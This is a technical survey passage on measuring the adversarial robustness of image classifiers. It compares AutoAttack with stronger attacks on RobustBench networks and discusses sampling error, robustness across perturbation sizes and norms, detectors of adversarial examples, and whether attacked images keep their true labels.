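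A wide gap between the accuracy a verifier certifies and the accuracy measured under attack is weak evidence that the attack missed adversarial examples. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification*, networks trained on PGD examples often do well under verifiers that split cases, while faster verifiers that only compute bounds fail to certify some of the same images. The bounds are loose because these networks were not trained to keep them tight.

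Verification is more promising at small perturbation sizes. There, *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports a 94% certification rate with α,β-CROWN for PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10. Running fast attacks first made verification five times faster, because the verifier could skip images with known adversarial examples. No comparable result seems to exist for a leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, where there is much more room for an attack to miss an adversarial example.

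Some papers compare certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack to check the certificate instead of the attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) makes this comparison at several perturbation sizes and finds that accuracy under AutoAttack is higher every time. If it had been lower, there would have been a mistake in the proof or the code, since no attack can succeed on an image with a valid certificate.

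### An attack that temporarily breaks the limit

Without a tight certificate, the best available check on AutoAttack is a stronger attack. AutoAttack overestimates robustness by at least the difference between the two results, and possibly by more. *AttackBench* has the same limitation because it compares attacks with what *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls an "empirical best solution".

Pan, Wu and colleagues report the largest comparison in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*. Their attack targets one wrong class at a time and uses the margin loss. Unusually, it lets the image leave the allowed region temporarily.

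The attack runs in blocks of 30 iterations and halves its step size α at the start of each block. The limit on pixel changes is ε + α for the first ten iterations of a block and ε for the rest, except for one iteration at ε − α, which pulls the image back towards the original. With ε = 8/255, the raised limit is 12/255 in the first block, 10/255 in the second and 9/255 in the third. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to ε and checks whether that copy fools the network, so an image outside the real limit never counts as a success. Pan and colleagues argue that temporarily exceeding ε helps the attack escape from poor solutions that it couldn't leave while staying within the limit.

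They ran the attack on 105 L∞ networks from RobustBench, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them. These are some of the results:

| Network | AutoAttack | Constraint relaxation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first-placed network | 73.71% | 73.59% | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, best network of 2023 with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 71.85% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, best network of 2023 | 71.07% | 70.99% | 0.08 |
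| CIFAR-10, mixed classifier from 2023 | 68.06% | 67.35% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 network by Cui and colleagues | 67.73% | 67.55% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, highest-scoring network | 42.67% | 42.57% | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, highest-scoring network | 59.64% | 59.70% | −0.06 |

The paper lists 30 CIFAR-10 networks individually. The median difference is about 0.1 points, and only two networks differ by more than 0.3. The order of the top five stays the same. Further down, the mixed classifier falls behind the network by Cui and colleagues, and two networks that were 0.03 points apart change places. AutoAttack was least accurate on the mixed classifier, which isn't surprising because the mixing can interfere with gradients, as it can in MixedNUTS.

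RobustBench still gives 73.71% as the best known robust accuracy of the top-ranked network, although Pan and colleagues measured 73.59%. Croce and colleagues have said they will adopt a new standard attack if it needs no tuning and consistently beats AutoAttack on many networks at a similar computational cost. Constraint relaxation has a good case for meeting these conditions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but a weaker one on ImageNet, where it did worse than AutoAttack on two of the five networks listed.

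Two general-purpose attacks may both give inaccurate results even when they agree. On the MeanSparse network in the table, their results differ by only 0.23 points, but both are about three points above the best known figure of 68.94%. This network is less ordinary than the others because of its added module, but most of the attacks in these comparisons follow similar gradients, so they are likely to miss some of the same adversarial examples.

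#### Luck, and where the savings come from

AutoAttack uses random starting points, so a small difference between its results and another attack's could be luck. Pan and colleagues checked this on the network by Cui and colleagues, where their own attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. They ran AutoAttack on those images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten of the images and succeeded in between 5% and 47% of runs on the other eight. The average success rate over all 18 was about 12.6%, so another run of AutoAttack would probably break only two or three of them.

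The new attack also takes far less computation. On the top-ranked network, it needed an average of 108 forward and 65 backward passes per image, compared with 5,810 and 1,431 for AutoAttack. Across all 105 networks, Pan and colleagues report that it needed on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes.

Most of this saving comes from aiming at only a few wrong classes and restarting only on images that had come close to an error, not from relaxing the limit. Without the relaxation, the attack gave robust accuracies of 73.71%, 72.12% and 71.61% on the top three networks in the paper's list, almost exactly what AutoAttack gives. The relaxation lowered these figures by another 0.12 to 0.27 points.

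However, the published counts don't quite match the published settings. An attack on one target class runs for up to 150 iterations, each with a backward pass. The 73.59% of images that survive should alone bring the average to at least 110 backward passes per image, not 65. The real saving may be smaller, though probably still large.

### Aiming at every wrong class

Several other attacks nearly match AutoAttack by aiming the margin loss at different classes in turn. MultiTargeted does this with PGD, choosing a new target at each restart. Adding it to AutoAttack lowered the scores of the top three networks on RobustBench in 2021 by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points, without changing their order.

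*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for using the margin. With ten classes, a network might give the correct class a probability of 0.11 on one changed image and every other class slightly less, so it is still right, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.2. On another changed image, it might give the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.7. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first image, even if it searches perfectly.

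Robey and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the margin. If the largest value of zⱼ − z_y over all wrong classes j and all allowed changes to the image is positive, the change that produces it is an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, no allowed change makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. The guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find.

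Their attack, BETA, searches for a separate change for each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. It uses RMSprop, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size of each variable. BETA takes 30 steps for each of nine wrong classes, or 270 gradient steps per image, which is about a seventh of what AutoAttack takes on an image that survives. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, BETA's robust accuracies were 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack's.

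Robey and colleagues say that BETA matches AutoAttack, which is fair if a difference of 17 images in 10,000 is negligible. But they also ran targeted Auto-PGD with 30 steps, which came within 0.01 to 0.15 points of AutoAttack and did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks. The comparison therefore supports targeting each class more than it supports BETA. Both attacks ranked the nine networks in the same order as AutoAttack.

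Other researchers have kept AutoAttack's basic design and tried to make better use of the computation. Scionis and colleagues describe two such methods. Adaptive AutoAttack tunes the attacks' settings automatically, and AutoAE builds an ensemble by deciding step by step how many iterations each attack should get. Al-Najjar and Jelasity proposed their hybrid loss for the same purpose.

### Which of the four attacks matter

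Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded what each component added. They tested four networks. Three had ordinary adversarial training: a 28-10 wide residual network, a smaller residual network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The fourth relied on obfuscated gradients. The table shows the share of images on which the attacks, started from random points, succeeded at an L∞ size of 8/255.

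| Attacks used | Wide residual network | Small residual network | Vision transformer | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| With targeted Auto-PGD added | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| With FAB added | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| With Square Attack added | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

On the three ordinary networks, FAB and Square Attack together broke one additional image out of 3,000 and made the evaluation about four times as long. On the wide residual network, they raised the average number of forward and backward passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. Random starting points and averaged gradients typically changed the success rate by 0.1 points or less, and sometimes lowered it.

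A sample of 1,000 images is too small to show very rare successes, but Croce and Hein's results on full test sets are similar. On all five of their CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 robustness, the complete ensemble gave exactly the same robust accuracy as targeted Auto-PGD alone. For L∞, the other attacks lowered robust accuracy further on a few networks, including the one by Mądry and colleagues.

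Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks aren't worth the compute on networks without obfuscated gradients. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a new network has them. Square Attack added 9.6 points on the fourth network, and without it the evaluator would have had no warning.

A precaution that takes less compute would be to run Square Attack on a sample of the surviving images. On the fourth network, 233 images survived the first three attacks, and Square Attack broke 96 of them, or about 41%. A sample of 20 would almost certainly have exposed the problem. A sample that small would miss milder gradient masking, so a few hundred images would be safer.

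### Run time and random seeds

Croce and colleagues measured run time and the effect of randomness by evaluating four networks with four random seeds each on one Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

| Network | Dataset and norm | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 11.8 hours |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, L2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 15.1 hours |
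| Wide ResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, L∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 6.6 hours |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, L∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 1.6 hours |

The first two networks have the same architecture. The second has about 25% more surviving images and took 28% longer to evaluate, as expected, because AutoAttack drops each image once an attack succeeds. The ImageNet evaluation took the least time because the network is small, most images fail early and RobustBench uses only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

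Since then, the leading networks have become much larger. Pan and colleagues put AutoAttack's running time on the same kind of processor at 114.6 hours for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network and 177 hours, more than a week, for the best network of 2023 with MeanSparse. Using several processors or newer ones shortens the wait, but comparing dozens of such networks still takes a lot of hardware.

The random seed hardly affects the result: the standard deviation across seeds is 0.016 points, or less than two images out of 10,000. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues found that clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 points between versions of the software libraries, probably because the versions resize images slightly differently. RobustBench therefore specifies which versions to use.

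The score can be this stable and still be wrong. In the test with 100 seeds, AutoAttack missed the same ten images every time, and errors that repeat on every run don't show up in the standard deviation.

### Fewer images, fewer steps

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* shortens its evaluation by leaving out FAB, using a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and cutting the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

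Using fewer images increases the sampling error. If a network's robust accuracy is p and the evaluator tests n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√( p · (1 − p) / n )

For p = 60%, this gives the values in the second column below. The last column is for comparing two equally robust networks on the same images, assuming that on 10% of the images exactly one of the two is right.

| Images tested | Standard error | 95% range | Standard error of the difference between two networks |
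|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.55 points | ±3.0 points | 1.00 points |
| 2,500 | 0.98 points | ±1.9 points | 0.63 points |
| 10,000 | 0.49 points | ±1.0 points | 0.32 points |

Even with the full test set, the sampling error is larger than most of the differences between AutoAttack and the stronger attacks. That error concerns how well the score predicts accuracy under attack on new images of the same kind. But when two attacks run on the same network and the same images, a difference of 12 images means that one attack broke 12 more, which anyone can check.

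If we only want to estimate the score on the full test set, the error is somewhat smaller, because the sample is part of that set. For a sample of 2,500 of 10,000 images, the error is 0.85 points.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes its slightly higher scores to borderline images that survive the shorter attacks, but its scores aren't consistently higher. Two CIFAR-10 networks score 0.4 and 0.6 points higher than on RobustBench, while a third scores the same. On CIFAR-100, one network scores the same and another scores lower, at 38.6% instead of 39.18%. A weaker attack can't lower robust accuracy on the same images, so if this is the same network, the choice of images must explain that last difference and could easily explain the others too.

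The 30-step results from Robey and colleagues also suggest that the number of steps matters less than the number of images. Targeted Auto-PGD alone, with 30 steps, gave figures at most 0.15 points above the full AutoAttack. An evaluator with limited compute should therefore cut attacks and steps first and keep all the images. For an even quicker estimate, Croce and colleagues ran targeted Auto-PGD on the whole test set with three target classes and 20 iterations each, or 60 gradient steps per image. The result was on average within 0.5 points of the full evaluation.

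A small sample is good enough when the effect is large. Torp and colleagues used 1,024 images to study networks whose accuracy fell by tens of points, so a sampling error of 1.5 points did not change their findings. Sampling error matters more when the improvement is small. The smallest gain in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* is 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, or ten images out of 2,500. If the two versions of the network disagreed on only 100 images, chance alone would typically produce a gap of that size.

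## What robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size leaves out

A perfect attack would find an adversarial example within 8/255 in L∞ whenever one existed, so the measured robust accuracy would be exact. But it would still cover only one perturbation size in one norm. It would also count any answer other than the original label as an error, even if people would give the changed image the same label as the model did.

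### One point on a curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes treating robustness as a function of ε. The curve of robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. But it can fall faster for one network than for another, as with these two invented models:

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
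| Model A | 94% | 88% | 80% | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Model B | 86% | 81% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 31% |

Model A would rank first on a leaderboard at 8/255, but at 12/255 model B is 15 points ahead. For almost a third of the images, the nearest adversarial example for model A is between 8/255 and 12/255 away, just beyond the leaderboard's limit. Training at a fixed ε could produce this pattern, since resisting larger changes does not lower the training loss.

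Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the ranking of four robust training methods on small CIFAR-10 networks changed with the perturbation size ε. Adversarial training came first at 1/255 with 62% robust accuracy, third at 4/255 with 32%, and last at 8/255 with 8%. A method designed for provable robustness had 57%, 43% and 27% at the same sizes. Of the 22 recent conference papers on robustness they checked, 12 gave results for only one ε.

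Leaderboard networks seem to switch order less often beyond the usual ε, at least in L∞. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 networks and found one pair that did, on ImageNet. One network had 53.9% robust accuracy at 4/255 and the other had 45.2%, but the second did better at larger perturbations. Rankings were less stable in L2, where 17 of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places as ε varied.

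Undefended networks usually classify unperturbed images (ε = 0) more accurately than robust ones. Bunzel compared robust networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 in L∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Whether a robust network makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an undefended network has 94% accuracy on clean images and 0% on images attacked at ε = 8/255, while a robust network has 86% and 60%. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes only if attackers change more than about 12% of the images.

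To avoid choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. They divide this area by that of an imaginary network that matches the best tested network on every image. This method still involves a choice, because it gives every perturbation size equal weight. On CIFAR-10 in L2, a network trained against L∞ perturbations had 71.1% robust accuracy at the usual size of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms. The second network scored slightly higher by area, 60.4% to 59.5%, because it did better against larger perturbations. Readers who care about a particular range of sizes need the curve itself, or at least several points on it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

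### Robustness in other norms

At the usual perturbation sizes, different norms allow very different changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but the L1 size of this change is about 96, eight times the usual L1 limit of 12. Changing twelve values from 0 to 1 stays within the L1 limit but exceeds the L∞ limit by a factor of 32. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) checked how often attacks in one norm produced examples that were also allowed in another. On CIFAR-10, no example from an L1 or L∞ attack was within the other norm's limit.

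Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack in three norms on networks trained in different ways. The perturbation limits for L∞, L2 and L1 were 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 3 and 40 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Trained against | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
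| ImageNet | L∞ | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 51.3% | 34.3% | 40.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ does well in L2 but has almost no robustness in L1. An attacker who could choose the norm would leave it with at most 11.3% accuracy. The two ImageNet networks are six points apart in L∞ but differ by 28 points in L2 and 32 in L1, so an L∞ score can't predict the other two. Figures within a row are harder to compare, because an L2 change of 0.5 isn't equivalent to an L∞ change of 8/255.

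Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in another, but often not much. For a given L2 size, a change has the largest L1 size when it affects all 3072 values equally, so any L2 change of up to 12/√3072, or about 0.217, stays within the L1 limit of 12. Adding robustness to L∞ changes of 8/255 barely raises this guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives a combined guarantee of 0.2188, less than half the usual L2 limit.

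Robustness to one norm can conflict with robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for an artificial dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones. An L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature by changing one value a lot, and an L∞ attacker can reverse all the weak features by changing each of them a little. To resist both attackers, a classifier would have to ignore all the features, which would leave it nothing to classify with. The proof doesn't show how severe the conflict is for photographs.

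Some harmless changes are large in all of these norms. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, although the picture looks the same. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) mentions an earlier finding that leading L∞-robust networks were vulnerable to shifts and rotations.

### Changes that are easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard test is unrealistically strong. They say a change of 8/255 alters images so much that a simple detector could reject nearly all of AutoAttack's adversarial examples.

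The detector comes from *SpectralDefense* (2021). It uses a Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns from coarse to fine, and a standard classifier that learns how strong each pattern usually is in clean and attacked images. One version applies the transform to the image and the other to the network's internal features. The table shows results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a random forest as the classifier. The last two columns show how many attacks both fooled the network and escaped detection.

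| Attack | Success without a detector | Undetected, image version | Undetected, feature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% | 18.8% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 42.7% | 40.7% |

*Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar contrast for another Fourier-based detector, which was 99% accurate against the fast gradient sign method and PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 50% accurate against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet.

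The contrast probably reflects the size of the changes more than the quality of the attacks. Nothing in AutoAttack favors changes smaller than the full ε, even when a much smaller change would fool an undefended network. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner adjust the size to each image. Lowering ε for every image wouldn't achieve the same thing, because the attack would then fail on images that need larger changes. A fairer comparison would search for the smallest ε at which AutoAttack succeeds on each image.

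The experiment also provides little evidence about the networks on RobustBench, which resist small changes. Carlini-Wagner too would need larger changes to fool them, and these might be easier to detect.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested ImageNet pictures reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels across. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the image version of their detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack examples at 32 pixels, 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. For Carlini-Wagner examples, the miss rate fell only from 48% to 41% as resolution rose. Larger images give the detector more changed pixels, which may explain the trend. At 4/255, the usual size for ImageNet, the miss rates for AutoAttack were 27.3%, 19.3% and 17.0%. At 1/255, AutoAttack still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, and the image version missed about half of its examples at every resolution. The feature version of the detector missed only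 6% to 7% even at 1/255.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images may not carry over to practical applications. Their data support this for detection, but they don't test whether the defences that do best on CIFAR-10 also do best on larger images. A different ranking on larger images would be a more direct objection to the leaderboard.

#### Replies to the criticism

There seems to be no detailed published rebuttal of this criticism. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* mentions it and replies that RobustBench is widely recognised and challenging, which doesn't address the argument. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites the criticism as one reason for using a milder test based on the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Its other reason is that AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which makes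 them hard to tell apart. A smaller ε would also separate such networks, without the risk that a network looks robust to a weak attack only because of gradient masking.

The best reply is that a threat model of 8/255 also allows every smaller change. An attacker worried about detection can use 1/255 on images where that is enough to fool the classifier, and by Lorenz and colleagues' own figures, some of these changes get past the detector. The attacker can also design the attack to evade the detector, as Carlini and Wagner did when they broke ten detectors in 2017.

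*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to fool both a classifier and a detector of adversarial examples. Earlier attacks on detectors combined the two goals in a weighted sum, which can waste much of the allowed change on fooling one far more than necessary while the other still gives the right answer. The 2021 attack works on one at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the classifier makes the desired mistake, then switches to the detector, and switches back if the classifier stops making that mistake.

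To avoid undoing earlier progress, each step also leaves out the part that would affect the other goal. If u is the gradient for the current goal and v the gradient for the other, the attack uses

u − (u · v / ‖v‖²) · v

With u = (1, 1) and v = (0, 1), this gives (1, 0), which still helps with the current goal and, for a small enough step, leaves the other unchanged. The attack reduced the accuracy of four published defences to 0%, and their detectors did worse than random guessing. For one of them, the Honeypot defence, the reported attack success rate had been 2% at an L∞ size of 0.01. The new attack reached 100% at the same size, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images. Bryniarski and colleagues didn't test the Fourier detector, so its robustness to such an attack is unknown. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) tries to strengthen detectors by training them on adversarial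 examples.

#### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a system classifies a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of it. It can then serve as a classifier that is robust within ε/2:

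1. Given a changed image within ε/2 of x, run the system. If it accepts the image, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of the changed image for one that it accepts, and use that answer.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is close enough and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so if the system accepts the image, its answer is correct. The search would take far too long on a real network, but the result is useful for judging claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best figure at the time, without extra training data, was about 79%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

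### Images that no longer show their class

RobustBench assumes that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their leading network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

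By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like an object of that class. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

People gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they had also labeled correctly all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%. But the attack didn't cause all of their errors. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unattacked versions, so roughly 300 of their 950 or so errors would probably have happened anyway. The network had also misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged.

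The study's scaling laws led to a similar ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this form:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching the human figure would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as training the leading network took.

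The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but they measure different things. The scaling law extrapolates very far from one training method and one family of networks, and a better method could have a different limit. The human figure probably overestimates human robustness, because AutoAttack perturbed the images to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might find more images that they would misjudge.

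90% is not a strict mathematical limit, because a classifier could in principle exceed it by keeping the original label on images that people had started to see as something else. The benchmark would count those answers as correct. A score of 100% at 8/255 would therefore be a bad sign for a classifier that is meant to agree with people.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the leading network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. This correction favours the network, because the study looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Attacking another network would also produce different adversarial images, so a fair comparison would need people to check those too.

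### Small changes and real use

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee that a network is safe to deploy. A real attacker may be able to put a sticker on an object, change the colours or rotate the picture, and none of these changes has to stay within 8/255. Croce and colleagues list patches, combinations of norms and changes unseen in training as possible additions to the benchmark. RobustBench already has separate leaderboards for common corruptions, which are changes to an image that can occur naturally. These leaderboards measure average accuracy, because no attacker is choosing the worst case.

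They defend measuring small-norm robustness anyway, partly because it has other uses. They cite work that uses robust networks for transfer learning, where a network trained on one task helps with another, and to make networks easier to interpret. They also found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on corrupted images and on two datasets of similar pictures from other sources. But networks with higher robust accuracy often have higher clean accuracy too, so the correlation doesn't show that robustness caused the improvement.

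Croce and colleagues also measured properties that robust accuracy doesn't measure. Robustness in L∞ varied greatly between classes and was especially poor for deer, although more robust networks tended to have smaller differences. Most L∞-robust networks were also underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Rescaling the logits after training greatly reduced the difference but didn't remove it.
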